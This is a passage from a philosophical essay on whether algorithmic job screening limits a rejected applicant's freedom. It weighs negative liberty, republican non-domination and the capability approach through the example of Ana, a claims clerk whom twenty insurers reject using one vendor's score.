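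These complications mostly disappear when a police officer stops a man who is walking home. The man did not need the officer's cooperation to walk, so the stop leaves him worse off than he was before and than he would have been if the officer had done nothing. On Berlin's account, even a lawful stop is interference, because a justified restriction still limits freedom.

The four cases differ mainly in how far the option depended on the other party's cooperation. A liberal can settle the doubtful cases by asking what each party is entitled to, but then most of the argument is about who owes what to whom, and freedom adds little to it. The alternative is to accept that people can limit one another's freedom without wronging one another. This seems better because it separates two easily confused questions, how much Ana has lost and whether she has a complaint against the insurer.

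### The employer's freedom

An essay on Berlin in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, defines liberty as the absence of "physically coercive interference or invasion of an individual's person and property". On that definition, the insurer has not limited Ana's liberty, because it has not touched her or her property. A law that forced the insurer to hire her would limit its freedom by taking away some of its control over its own money and premises.

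This argument has force even for people who are not libertarians. A contract needs two willing parties, and Ana relies on that principle as much as the insurer does. She may turn down a job because she dislikes the office, without explaining herself to anyone. People also live by their values partly by choosing whom to work with. A woman hiring a carer for her father would lose a good deal of control over her life if an official could choose the carer. A claim to somebody's offer is a claim to restrain that person, which illustrates Berlin's general point that "the liberty of some must depend on the restraint of others".

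The argument is much stronger for the woman hiring a carer than for a large insurer. A company has no life of its own to lead, so its freedom matters because of its owners, staff and customers, and a rule about how it screens applicants would barely affect how they live. The law could also require the insurer to correct mistakes in Ana's record, explain its decision or have a person read her application, without requiring it to hire her. Freedom of contract supports the insurer's right to refuse her, but gives much weaker support to a right to refuse her by any method it likes.

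Liberals can also condemn particular refusals on other grounds. If the insurer had rejected Ana because of her religion, she would have lost the same job, so the amount of freedom she lost cannot explain why that refusal would be worse. The usual explanation is that discrimination is unfair or treats her as an inferior. If the insurer had signed a contract and then cancelled it after she resigned from her old job, it would have broken a promise.

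Discrimination may still be relevant to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that respecting people includes not constraining them, even when they could not have acted anyway. This would explain why a woman who lacks the qualifications for a job can object to a rule that bars women from it. But a liberal who says this cares about how people treat one another as well as how many options they have.

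### Twenty permissible refusals

Suppose twenty insurers within reach of Ana's home employ claims clerks, and each honestly and lawfully rejects her application for the job. If no single rejection wrongs her, it is hard to see how all twenty together could.

Robert Nozick discussed a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Twenty-six men and twenty-six women want to marry, and everybody agrees on how desirable each person is. The most desirable man and woman marry, then the next two do, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary, because the other fifty people acted within their rights. He may be right, but Carter distinguishes acting freely from being free to act. The last two can choose voluntarily and still have very few options.

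On Carter's measure, it also matters whether the twenty insurers decide independently. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing someone like Ana. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refuse her is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If they all use the same score with the same cut-off, either all of them refuse her or none does, so the chance is 90 per cent. Ana is then much less likely to find work as a claims clerk, even though no insurer has become stricter. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have raised this worry about shared hiring software.

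This calculation again treats a refusal as prevention. A liberal who thinks a refusal is only an omission can reach a similar conclusion by considering money. In *Freedom and money*, Cohen argues against Berlin that poor people are not free to do many things that others are. If someone without money tries to leave a shop with a jacket, the shopkeeper or the police will stop her. Even if twenty refusals only fail to give Ana a wage, living without one exposes her to interference from shopkeepers, landlords and ticket inspectors. Berlin would have replied that this confuses liberty with the means of using it. But Cohen seems right, because an inspector who puts a passenger off a train is interfering with her, however good his reasons.

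The insurers are not necessarily to blame. Under a test Carter borrows from Kramer, something contributes to a person's unfreedom if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce that unfreedom. Each of the twenty refusals seems to meet this test, since any one insurer could have given Ana a wage by hiring her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a recent suggestion that people can be answerable for the obstacles they cause without deserving blame. If so, Ana could reasonably ask each insurer to explain its refusal, and a good explanation might be all it owes her.

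### A minimum income and a fair chance

Berlin thought that everyone should have a minimum area of freedom that others must not invade, because without it people cannot develop their abilities or even conceive of different ends to pursue. If Cohen is right about money, a person needs some income to be safe from interference even in ordinary activities, so a liberal who wants to guarantee this minimum area has a reason to guarantee an income.

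Paying for it means taxing people, which restricts their freedom. Berlin insisted that "liberty is liberty, not equality", so giving up freedom for equality is still a loss. But he made an exception for sacrifices that materially increase the liberty of others, and on Cohen's view, giving money to someone who has none does that. Hayek supported a public minimum for people who cannot support themselves in the market, although he did not think that unemployment made them unfree. So liberals can object in at least two ways if Ana becomes destitute, and only one depends on Cohen's argument.

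But a minimum income would not get Ana back into claims work. She would have food, a home and some choice about how to spend her days, which is far more than the man in the pit has, but her fifteen years of experience would be of little use.

Liberals could also appeal to fair opportunity. John Rawls argued that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever their class of origin. By that principle, it would be unfair for a score to mark Ana down for growing up in a poor district. Liberals can consistently accept the principle, since Berlin said that liberty is not the only goal, but their complaint would then be about fairness rather than liberty. The principle also gives them no grounds to object if the score is accurate and treats every class alike.

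A liberal who cares about overall freedom could also support laws that limit how many insurers rely on one vendor's score, or that require each insurer to consider some applicants whom the score rejects. Such laws would interfere a little with the insurers' choice of software and hiring methods. They would not force any insurer to hire Ana, but they would make it less likely that a single judgement about her leads every insurer to reject her.

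## Is a person unfree if a screener could shut her out at will?

For Carter and Kramer, how free Ana is depends on how likely other people are to get in her way. Republican philosophers, who are named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, think it also depends on what others have the power to do to her. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave may do as he likes for years, but only because his master lets him, so republicans regard him as unfree the whole time.

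### Power that nobody uses

On Pettit's definition, an agent dominates a person in a choice if it can remove, replace or misrepresent her options at will, or more or less at will. Republicans traditionally called such power arbitrary, which Pettit takes to mean unchecked, not unjust. An employer who could fire people for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets everyone speak freely at election time.

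Almost everyone is at somebody's mercy in small matters, so Pettit objects seriously only to domination that affects the *basic liberties*. These are choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking to others, moving house and making contracts. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* also lists changing one's occupation and employer. Everyone must be able to exercise the basic liberties at the same time. Presumably, then, Ana has no basic liberty to join any firm she likes, because the firm has to agree. But she can have a basic liberty to look for work and to accept it from anyone willing to hire her.

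Pettit's *eyeball test* sets how much protection people need. They should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any reason that comes from the other person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, since a timid person may cringe before someone who cannot interfere with her and a defiant slave may feel no fear of his master. The protection need not be complete. The prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a rich man who could otherwise bully his neighbours.

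### The doorkeeper

Berlin held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those a person has no wish to use, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Pettit accepts this and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors whenever he likes. If there is a doorkeeper, the person goes through the doors only with his permission, even if he never shuts any.

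Republicans make a similar argument about flattery. Hamilton gives the example of someone who flatters a belligerent partner to avoid the partner's temper. On the republican view, she is still unfree because her partner decides whether she gets any peace. Like the prisoner, she has only adapted to the power she lives under. If freedom were only the absence of interference, successful flattery would make her free.

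Defenders of negative liberty have a good answer to this. On Carter's account, she is already less free because she cannot both speak her mind and be left in peace. So the flatterer's case doesn't show that unused power matters in itself. To test that, we need a case where nothing the weaker party does affects how likely the stronger party is to interfere.

### Two banks

Suppose Harbour Bank and Mill Bank each have 10,000 customers and close 200 accounts every year. At Harbour, the manager can close any account for any reason or none. He acts on impulse, so customers can't reduce their risk through flattery or good conduct. Mill closes an account only if it has received money from an account on a police list of suspected frauds. The customer can then appeal to an outside reviewer, who can reopen her account if the listing was a mistake. Mill's 200 closures are those that remain after review.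 Customers can't control who sends them money, so they can't reduce their risk at Mill either.

Each customer therefore faces a 2 per cent chance of losing her account, whichever bank she uses. If fifty of the sets of actions that Carter would count depend on the account, the risk of closure adds 50 × 0.02 = 1 to her expected preclusion at either bank. On his measure, she is equally free at both.

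On Pettit's account, Harbour dominates its customers because its manager could close any account at will. An employee at Mill who closed an account without a listing would be breaking the rule, and the reviewer would reverse his decision. Pettit distinguishes worrying that someone is likely to interfere from worrying that he has the power to interfere. Customers of both banks have equal reason to worry about the likelihood, but Harbour's customers also have reason to worry about the power.

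Most people would probably rather bank with Mill. Carter could reply that they doubt the figures, because a manager who answers to nobody might close 2 per cent of accounts this year and 20 per cent next year, and so they are still worried about risk. This explains much of the preference, but perhaps not all of it. Someone who fully accepted the figures might still resent that her access to her own wages depended on one man's mood.

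The disagreement matters less in practice. A regulator can learn from a bank's contracts whether anyone may close accounts at will, long before enough accounts have been closed to estimate the risk. So even someone who cares only about risk has a reason to look for unchecked power.

If Mill's directors can rewrite its rule overnight, its customers depend on the directors' will in much the same way as Harbour's customers depend on the manager's. Domination also comes in degrees. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, discusses a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. The bank dominates applicants less if they can go to another bank, if they want the money as a financial cushion rather than to buy a home, and if somebody at the bank has to answer for the results.

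These degrees are hard to turn into a measure. Pettit lists five ways in which domination can vary, including how much the stronger party would lose by interfering and whether its power is lasting or just a lucky opportunity. He asks whether a person has the status of a free citizen, and does not combine the five into one figure. This gives Carter an advantage when someone has to compare two partly checked systems.

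### Deployers, vendors and machines

Who has the power is clear at Harbour Bank but much less clear in most screening. In Ana's case, the obvious candidate is the insurer. Whether it dominates her depends partly on whether refusing to hire someone can be interference. Maas would say that it can, because Maas counts withholding the means to a person's goal as interference when one could provide them. Taken literally, this implies that Ana interferes with every employer whose offer she turns down. The idea of basic liberties gives a more sensible limit. An insurer has little power over Ana's liberty to find work if it can refuse her one job out of many, but a great deal if it is the only insurer in town.

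An organisation usually has more power over people who already work for it. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) discuss companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which assign short tasks to drivers and riders through apps. They define *algorithmic domination* as subjection to a dominating power whose operations are directly determined, at least in part, by an algorithm, so instructions can reach people without a human manager.

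Muldoon and Raekstad's evidence comes from studies done around the late 2010s. Research from 2016 found that Uber's app did not tell drivers a passenger's destination before they accepted the trip. In a 2015 study, drivers whose average rating fell below 4.7 feared losing their work. Some workers lost their accounts because of an algorithm's decision, without warning or any right to contest it. The apps may have changed since, but the argument rests mainly on who controls them.

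They argue that the algorithm is a tool, and that the owners and managers dominate workers by acting as a group. These people's choice to introduce the system and keep it running is what matters morally. Better pay would not end the domination, because the company would still have the power to cut that pay. The software itself need not be a problem. CoopCycle, a federation of delivery co-operatives, also has a program that matches riders with orders, but the workers own and manage the businesses that use it.

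In hiring and lending, both the vendor of a screening program and the company that uses it have power over applicants. Maas explains this through dependence: if a person needs someone else to act before she can reach her goal, the other has power over her. A loan applicant depends on the bank's approval, and so indirectly on the people who built the bank's program. Maas groups builders and banks together as holders of this power, because so many people shape the result that nobody can isolate one person's influence. But their powers differ in ways that matter for remedies. A bank can move its cut-off or overrule the program, while changing how the program treats a postcode may require the vendor.

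In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) assesses power by its degree (how strongly it affects a person), scope (how much of her life it covers) and concentration (how many people are subject to it). The insurer has a high degree of power over Ana, but only about one job. The vendor affects each decision less, because its customers choose their own cut-offs, but its power is more concentrated. Lazar's example is Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Northpointe's chief executive could influence thousands of cases in many places by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could affect bail decisions across jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

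The software itself might also have power. Lazar thinks something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies a fixed formula does not meet these conditions, so the power belongs to the people who control it. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have power over their users. A hiring system might too if it developed its own criteria faster than anyone could check them.

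Muldoon and Raekstad mention a case where a legislator sets up machines to rule people and dies soon afterwards. They call this algorithmic domination but do not settle whether only agents can dominate. In workplaces, they would hold the bosses responsible even if the system no longer needed human help, because the bosses decided to use it.

### Exclusion that nobody planned

Suppose the twenty insurers near Ana each bought the same score separately. None of them knows what the others use, and the vendor does not know how the insurers set their cut-offs. Ana cannot get work as a claims clerk, although nobody set out to exclude her from the whole trade.

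On Pettit's account, the twenty insurers together do not dominate her. Only an agent can dominate, and a group is an agent only if its members knowingly follow a plan towards a common goal. A team of lifeguards with a ready response to each kind of emergency would be an agent, but the insurers have no common plan. A dominator must also know it has the means to interfere, because otherwise it cannot interfere at will.

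Requiring awareness seems to give vendors a reason not to find out how their scores are used. If an auditor told the vendor that its score was settling all twenty decisions, the vendor would start to dominate applicants when it read the report. This makes some sense, since only then could it deliberately shut someone out of the trade. A partial answer to the incentive problem is that the vendor can know it has power over applicants without knowing about Ana or every cut-off. It knows who its customers are and that it can change the scores they receive, which seems to be enough. The insurers can more plausibly claim ignorance.

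Other republicans think domination does not always require an agent. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, describe an example from Dorothea Gädeke in which a mugger in a park could overpower men and women alike. In a sexist society, he would face punishment for robbing a man but might get away with robbing a woman. Gädeke concludes that only the women are dominated, and that their domination comes from the laws and norms that leave them unprotected, whether or not a mugger ever turns up. Two applicants with the same mistaken score may differ in a similar way if one has a union that will fight the decision and the other has nobody.

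Maas sees digital domination as a symptom of a different social structure, an economic order in which companies can develop and introduce new systems with little public control. This explains how such systems can dominate people who do not belong to any disadvantaged group.

Pettit gives structures a more limited role. He counts poverty, racist norms and employers' bargaining advantages as a sort of structural domination, but only because they put people in the power of particular agents. Muldoon and Raekstad describe the same effect in the labour market. Workers have to work for some employer, though not for any particular one, which lets employers dictate the contract.

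This makes Ana's exclusion dangerous even if nobody planned it. Suppose the only employer left is a small broker that does not use the software. The broker knows she cannot afford to leave, so it can cut her hours or insult her with little fear of losing her. The twenty insurers do not dominate her, but their unconnected refusals have put her in the broker's power.

### Rules instead of officials

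If domination means depending on another person's will, replacing people with fixed rules might reduce it. Sparks and Jayaram make this argument about government, where officials must decide how general laws apply to particular cases. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has a lot of discretion, because the standard is vague and the authorities often accept his judgement. A program has no will, applies its rule consistently, and does not respond to how deferential someone is.

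Pettit accepts official discretion if people can contest decisions and have good reason to trust the officials. They must also have equal influence over the laws that bind those officials, and the laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even if these conditions are met, a person still depends on an officer's choice when the police search her against her will. They add that trust in government agents is hard to secure in practice.

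Software can also carry out the will of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram accept this and give the example of a bank's loan algorithm. The algorithm merely carries out the bankers' will if citizens have no influence over who runs the bank, customers cannot contest its decisions, and those decisions do not rest on reasons that everyone could accept. To avoid this, the people's representatives (or those they delegate to) should set up the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should use only factors that everyone can accept. But even a rule that the powerful impose has some value, since people who know it in advance can plan around it and need not curry favour.

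Ana's insurer does not meet these conditions, and few private employers would. She may still get the smaller benefit of a known rule, because she knows that the cut-off is 70 and that no recruiter's mood affected her result. But she can plan around the rule only if it stays the same and she can find out what would raise her score. A vendor that retrains its program every month may change the rule without notice. Maas also notes that people can see the inputs and outputs of many such programs, but not exactly how one leads to the other.

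Sparks and Jayaram see a drawback even in a well-designed automated system. A person subject to an official's decision can blame or resent him, and he is vulnerable to her blame, so each has some power over the other. Blaming a program makes no sense, and its designer may be able to say truthfully that he did not foresee the result. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, because people can still criticise an automated system, and that may be enough for a democratic community.

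### More than a complaints form

All these proposals rely on *contestation*, an affected person's effective power to challenge a decision or the rule behind it. A complaints form does not give her this power if nobody has to act on what she writes. In the research on gig work that Muldoon and Raekstad describe, workers with questions often received a template reply or ended up in an automated question-and-answer system. Their complaints did not limit what the company could do.

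Maas makes a similar point about companies that invite the public to help design AI systems. If the developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to follow, participants depend on the developers' goodwill, much as subjects depend on a benevolent dictator's. Transparency alone does not solve this, because a dictator can be open about his plans. The European Union's AI Act also leaves a lot to goodwill, since its preamble says that organisations assessing the impact of a high-risk system "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate. Maas would have the law require an independent party in the design process to advise on whom to include and check what the developers did with participants' input.

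Lazar argues that even power that produces good results is justified only if the right people exercise it and follow proper procedures. People should be able to understand why a decision went against them and to contest it. Decision-makers should face review, and possibly dismissal for persistent misconduct.

Being able to challenge the decision would not entitle Ana to the job, and it would amount to control only if she got the reasons while the post was still open, someone outside the hiring team could make the insurer reconsider, and the insurer would face consequences for ignoring that person. She would also have to be able to challenge the rule itself, because her score of 61 may be correct and her real objection may be that the program marks people down for years they spent caring for a parent. The vendor may have made that choice, so she would need some way to reach the vendor too,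 as a rejected American applicant tried to do by suing a software vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Appeals bring back some of the human discretion that automation removed. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the initial decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it, so it still helps if that decision did not depend on anyone's will. A right to appeal that each applicant has to use alone also mainly helps those with time and money. A union or regulator that could challenge the rule for everyone would probably be a stronger check on the vendor, although each applicant would then depend on which cases it chose to take.

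### Could everyone dominate everyone?

Some critics think Pettit's definition makes domination inescapable. In Pettit's account of the argument, which Niko Kolodny takes up from Thomas Simpson, any large enough group could join together and interfere with anyone. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, such groups already dominate everybody.

In a reply developed with Frank Lovett, Pettit distinguishes cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone from cases where it is only possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Only an existing agent can dominate, and strangers who have never thought of ganging up on someone are not yet an agent. But the hostile racists in a café do dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up when he told the newcomer to get out.

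Kolodny answers that people's ignorance of their own strength is hardly an external constraint on them, and that they will probably discover their strength. Pettit grants that they may, but says this shows only that domination is likely, not that it has begun.

The reply seems right, but it makes a lot depend on how easily people can act together. Twenty insurers with separate records would have to contact one another and agree on a plan to blacklist someone. If they all used one vendor's platform and it offered a shared list of rejected applicants, each could join in by ticking a box. They would not dominate anyone as a group until they knowingly joined in, but a regulator would have good reason to step in earlier.

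### Power and rank

Kolodny also thinks republicans misunderstand what is wrong with slavery and caste. In his view, the main problem is that slavery and caste make some people inferior to others. As Pettit explains the theory, one person can be another's inferior because the other has power over her, because she has less power over third parties, or because people show her less regard without good reason. The inequality must also show in practice, for example when the stronger party uses or welcomes the power or the weaker one submits to it. It is less objectionable if it is brief, limited to one context or easy to escape.

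Parts of this theory suit screening well. Unlike a single rejection, a low score that follows Ana from one employer to the next is not brief or limited, and it may lead people to think less of her. But Kolodny holds that only an individual human being can be somebody's superior. The insurer, the vendor and the software therefore could not make Ana their inferior, which seriously limits the theory when organisations hold most of the power.

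Pettit replies that people under a master complain mainly about what he can do to them, and only secondarily about their low rank. He also quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", so two theories can be based on the same examples but focus on different complaints. Pettit treats the two theories as distinct ideals, each with its own attractions.

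Kolodny's theory gives a further reason to keep the complaint about power, because it makes inferiority depend partly on people's attitudes. If the weaker party refuses to submit, and the stronger party neither uses nor welcomes its power, she is no longer its inferior. But the stronger party still has that power, just as a prisoner who has learned to like prison is still confined.

### Having no master is not enough

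In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) agree that domination makes people unfree but deny that its absence is enough to make them free. They describe a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. Nobody interferes with her, but her husband dominates her. A wheelchair user needs nobody's permission to vote but cannot get up the stairs to the polling station. Someone else grew up in a closed religious community whose leaders restricted what people could learn and which roles they could take. This person may have enough money to leave, and nobody would stop them, but they have never had a fair chance to develop independent values.

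Rubel and colleagues call their ideal *ecological non-domination*. To be free, a person must not be subject to domination, and she must also have quality of agency, which means that her beliefs and desires are authentic and that she formed them competently, with an adequate range of options, social support and the means to act on them. A person can have much of one without the other. Russia's oligarchs can buy football clubs and superyachts, but they are safe only while the regime favours them. The oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky spent nearly ten years in prison after getting into a power struggle with the government.

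Rubel and colleagues argue that algorithmic systems can threaten both parts of freedom. Such systems can help one party dominate another, and they can exploit weaknesses in people's agency, for instance when an app encourages a habit its users would rather not have. A rule against domination might not stop a company from doing this, especially if users could easily leave.

They seem to overstate how far Pettit's theory neglects the wheelchair user. Pettit holds that someone who is unable to take an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice, and he wants society to remove obstacles such as ill health and lack of resources or information. His theory has more trouble with the person from the religious community, whose wishes come from a restricted upbringing.

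If Ana's twenty insurers reject her separately, without knowing about one another, her position is closest to that of the wheelchair user. Claims work can be out of her reach without anyone dominating her. If no other employer will take her either, she cannot pursue the career she chose, even though she still wants it and has no master.

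## Can autonomy be judged by what people are really able to do and be?

According to the capability approach, Ana's freedom depends on what she can actually do and be, regardless of what limits her. Twenty unconnected refusals can therefore deprive her of a real opportunity, whether each one interfered with her or only failed to help her. But philosophers and economists developed the approach mainly to judge whole lives and societies, and it is much harder to apply to one company's decision about one applicant.

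### From resources to capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, asked what a society should try to equalise. John Rawls had proposed *primary goods*, things any rational person would want, such as rights, opportunities and income. Sen replied that people differ greatly in what they can do with the same goods. A disabled man may need a larger income than his neighbours to get around as easily, but Rawls's principle gives him nothing extra for his disability. Sen suggested comparing people's *basic capabilities* instead, such as being able to move about, get enough to eat and take part in community life.

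In the capability approach, a *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being employed, and a *capability* is her real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of someone who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She has the formal freedom to vote but not the capability. Likewise, Ana may apply to any insurer, but she has no real opportunity to work for one if none of them would ever hire her.

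*Conversion factors* determine how much a person can get out of a resource. A bicycle makes her mobile only if she can ride it, her society allows it and the roads are decent. Suppose Ana has fifteen years' experience in claims work. She can convert this resource into a job only if employers recognise it. If they rely on a score that leaves it out, she still has her skills, but they are much less useful to her. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, describe AI tools as bottlenecks for people's functionings, because the tools help determine what people can achieve.

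Looking only at functionings would hide some important differences. Ratti and Graves repeat a standard example in which one person fasts and another starves. Neither eats, but the first could. Similarly, a count of people in jobs would treat a clerk who has retired early the same as a clerk whom every insurer rejects.

Which options a person can combine also matters. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both. Carter also counts combinations, but only to see which ones other people close off. A capability theorist also considers combinations that a person loses through illness, distance or bad luck.

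Sen did not draw up a definitive list of capabilities, and he thought their relative importance depended on the society. Martha Nussbaum wanted a theory of basic justice, so in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) she adds the idea of human dignity and a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment. In her theory, a just society secures a threshold level of each for everyone. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes a capability as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility". Ana has the internal formation through her training and experience, but the insurers' refusals take away the external possibility.

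### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

Sen thought that asking people how satisfied they are, though simpler, could mislead. A disabled man may be content because he has a cheerful temperament, expects little from life or believes he will be rewarded after death. If we measured need by satisfaction, he would lose his claim to help, although being content makes him no more able to get around. People in deprivation may also form *adaptive preferences*, lowering their expectations to cope.

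Satisfaction surveys could therefore make a screening system look better the longer it excludes people. If Ana stops wanting office work after her tenth rejection, she may report less frustration than after her first, and a vendor could mistake this for satisfaction.

This view need not treat people like Ana as if they did not know their own minds. Her new preference may be sensible, because it saves her from chasing jobs she cannot get. If she takes up gardening and loves it, nobody has to tell her that she is wrong to love it. But her happiness does not show that the refusals were justified or that nobody owes her anything.

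Sen thought people's feelings should count. He criticised Rawls for making happiness irrelevant to what a person can claim, and objected only to using happiness as the sole measure.

### London and Heidari's model

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn the capability approach into a mathematical model of how AI systems affect people, including those who never use the systems themselves. One example is a job-seeker whose application depends on résumé-screening software that she may not know about.

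In the model, a person chooses a bundle of resources, x, from the set X of bundles available to her. It may include money, goods, and information such as news of a vacancy. She also chooses a way of using them, f, from the set F of ways open to her. The result depends on her own characteristics, c, and on the society she lives in, s, neither of which she can change at the moment of choice. Together they produce a combination of functionings, b, which we can think of as one possible life:

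b = f(x; s, c)

Her *freedom*, Q, is the set of all the lives she could reach by choosing x and f. Some of these may be dreadful, so London and Heidari separately define her *real freedom*, Q*, which contains only the lives that meet a minimum standard for every basic capability. If r(b) stands for the levels of those capabilities in life b, and θ for the minimum levels, then:

Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

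Here ≥ means at least as high on every item, so excellent health cannot make up for having no control over one's surroundings.

Q* takes no account of what the person herself values, so the model also has a function v, which scores each life separately on each of her goals. It represents her considered values, while u represents her passing preferences. The scores stay separate because some people do not think everything they care about fits on one scale. One life beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Her *maximal life plans*, M(Q, v), are the lives in Q that no other life in Q beats.

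London and Heidari then give two necessary conditions for a morally permissible interaction, by which they mean anything another agent or an AI system does that changes her resources, her characteristics or her social conditions. A prime (′) marks her situation afterwards:

Condition 1: Q*′ is not empty.

Condition 2: for every life b in M(Q, v), there is a life b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) ≥ v(b).

Condition 1 requires that at least one life above the basic minimum is still open to her. It allows Q* to shrink, because she might reasonably give up some options in return for something else. Condition 2 requires that, for each life that was among her best by her own values, one at least as good is still open to her. Other people may remove her lesser options without breaching this condition.

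### Four lives for Ana

Suppose Ana wants to do skilled work and to have time for her elderly father. She scores four possible lives from 0 to 10 on each goal.

| Possible life | Skilled work | Time for her father | Above every basic minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk at the insurer | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| Receptionist at a dental surgery | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Part-time shop assistant | 2 | 6 | Yes |
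| Night shifts at a distant warehouse | 3 | 2 | No, because they would ruin her health |

Before the insurer's decision, Q contains all four lives and Q* contains the first three. M(Q, v) contains only the claims clerk's life, which is better than the receptionist's on skilled work, equal to it on time for her father, and better than the other two lives on both goals.

The refusal removes that life from Ana's options. Condition 1 still holds, because she can live decently as a receptionist or shop assistant. Condition 2 fails, because no remaining life scores at least 9 for skilled work and at least 7 for time with her father.

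This describes Ana's loss quite well. She has lost the life she valued most, though she is not destitute. If another insurer nearby offered her the same work and hours, she could still have a life scoring 9 and 7, and Condition 2 would hold. Fifty more vacancies for shop assistants would not satisfy the condition.

But keeping the goals separate makes Condition 2 very strict. Suppose the insurer turns Ana down but finds her a more senior post elsewhere, which scores 10 for skilled work and 6 for time with her father. She might be delighted, but Condition 2 would still fail because 6 is less than 7. The exchange would pass under the model only if her values let her combine the two goals into one score.

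### One post and three hundred applicants

The example assumed that the post was in Ana's option set before the insurer decided. If so, it was presumably in the other applicants' sets too. Suppose there are 300 applicants, and each values the post most and has nothing as good to fall back on. Whoever the insurer hires, Condition 2 fails for the other 299. A fair lottery would have the same result, and leaving the post empty would make the condition fail for all 300. The insurer therefore has no permissible way to proceed. By the same reasoning, a couple who buy the last house for sale in a village wrong everyone else who badly wanted it.

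For a post like this one, either every refusal violates Condition 2 or none does. If the post is in Ana's option set, Q, any refusal removes it. One could argue that it was never in Q, because Q contains only what she can reach by her own choices and she cannot make the insurer hire her. But then the refusal takes nothing from Q, and Condition 2 is met even if the insurer rejected her because of her religion.

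London and Heidari say that a person may pursue her life plan only if she does not infringe other people's basic entitlements. This does not solve the problem, because no applicant has a basic entitlement to the post. They leave the ranking of competing claims to a theory of justice. That seems right, but without such a theory the insurer cannot use Condition 2 to determine whom it may refuse.

We could change the baseline, as defenders of negative liberty do, and count the post as Ana's option only if she already has it or has a right to it. Condition 2 would then rule out an insurer's cancelling a signed contract, but not an ordinary refusal. London and Heidari's definition of coercion similarly treats a threat as coercive only if the person making it has no independent right to impose the restriction. But most of the argument would then be about rights, and Ana's fifteen years in claims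 work would matter only if they had given her a right to the post.

If we rely on the threshold in Condition 1, we avoid that argument but still overlook the same fifteen years, because the insurer may refuse anyone who can still live decently. The threshold also handles a series of refusals badly. Suppose Ana needs a job to stay above the minimum, and twenty employers reject her in turn. After each of the first nineteen refusals, she could still get a job from a remaining employer. Only the twentieth refusal empties Q*, so only the twentieth employer breaches the condition, although it did the same as the others.

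It may be better to put a fair chance of the post in Ana's option set, rather than the post itself, so that only unfair refusals count as wrongs. London and Heidari already judge freedom by the lives open to a person before she chooses, rather than by the life she ends up with. If 300 equally good applicants enter a fair lottery, each has a 1 in 300 chance, and the losers have received all they were due. But if a program misread Ana's record and gave her no chance, it would have deprived her of something she was due.

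It has two problems. First, a 1 in 300 chance of becoming a claims clerk is hardly a real opportunity to become one, just as a lottery ticket is hardly a real opportunity to be rich. Second, most insurers do not choose applicants by lottery. Ana scored 61 and the cut-off is 70, so she has no chance at all. We therefore need to know which facts about her the insurer may use to reduce her chances, and that again requires a theory of fair selection.

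The first problem becomes less serious if we consider all the employers together. If twenty insurers decide independently, Ana may have a good chance of at least one offer, which is a real opportunity to work in claims. That chance is much smaller if they all use the same score. Capability may therefore be a better test of a labour market than of a single refusal.

Wall's distinction between having an interest in an option and having a claim to it suggests a more modest use for Condition 2. He describes a person's best option set as the best she can have while others get what they can fairly claim. If everyone has such a set, society has given people all the options it owes them, but Wall warns that some may still lack options they need to live on their own terms. We could use Condition 2 to judge whether Ana has lost something she needs for the life she has chosen. If the condition isn't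 met, that would not prove that the insurer had wronged her, but the insurer would owe her a better reason than it would owe someone with three other offers.

### Who decides which capabilities count?

Not every capability deserves protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, which is trivial, and a husband's ability to be violent towards his wife, which is evil. Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. A detailed list may impose one view of the good life, but an approach without a list may give too little guidance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* lists both illiberalism and under-theorisation among the criticisms of Sen's version.

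Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek work on an equal basis with others, which would protect Ana's chance to compete but not her place in her trade. Ratti and Graves also point out that it is unclear where Nussbaum's threshold lies. London and Heidari's model partly addresses the worry about imposing values, because its list sets only a minimum and each person's own values determine which lives are best for her. But the insurer does not know Ana's values, and it could hardly work out those of all 300 applicants.

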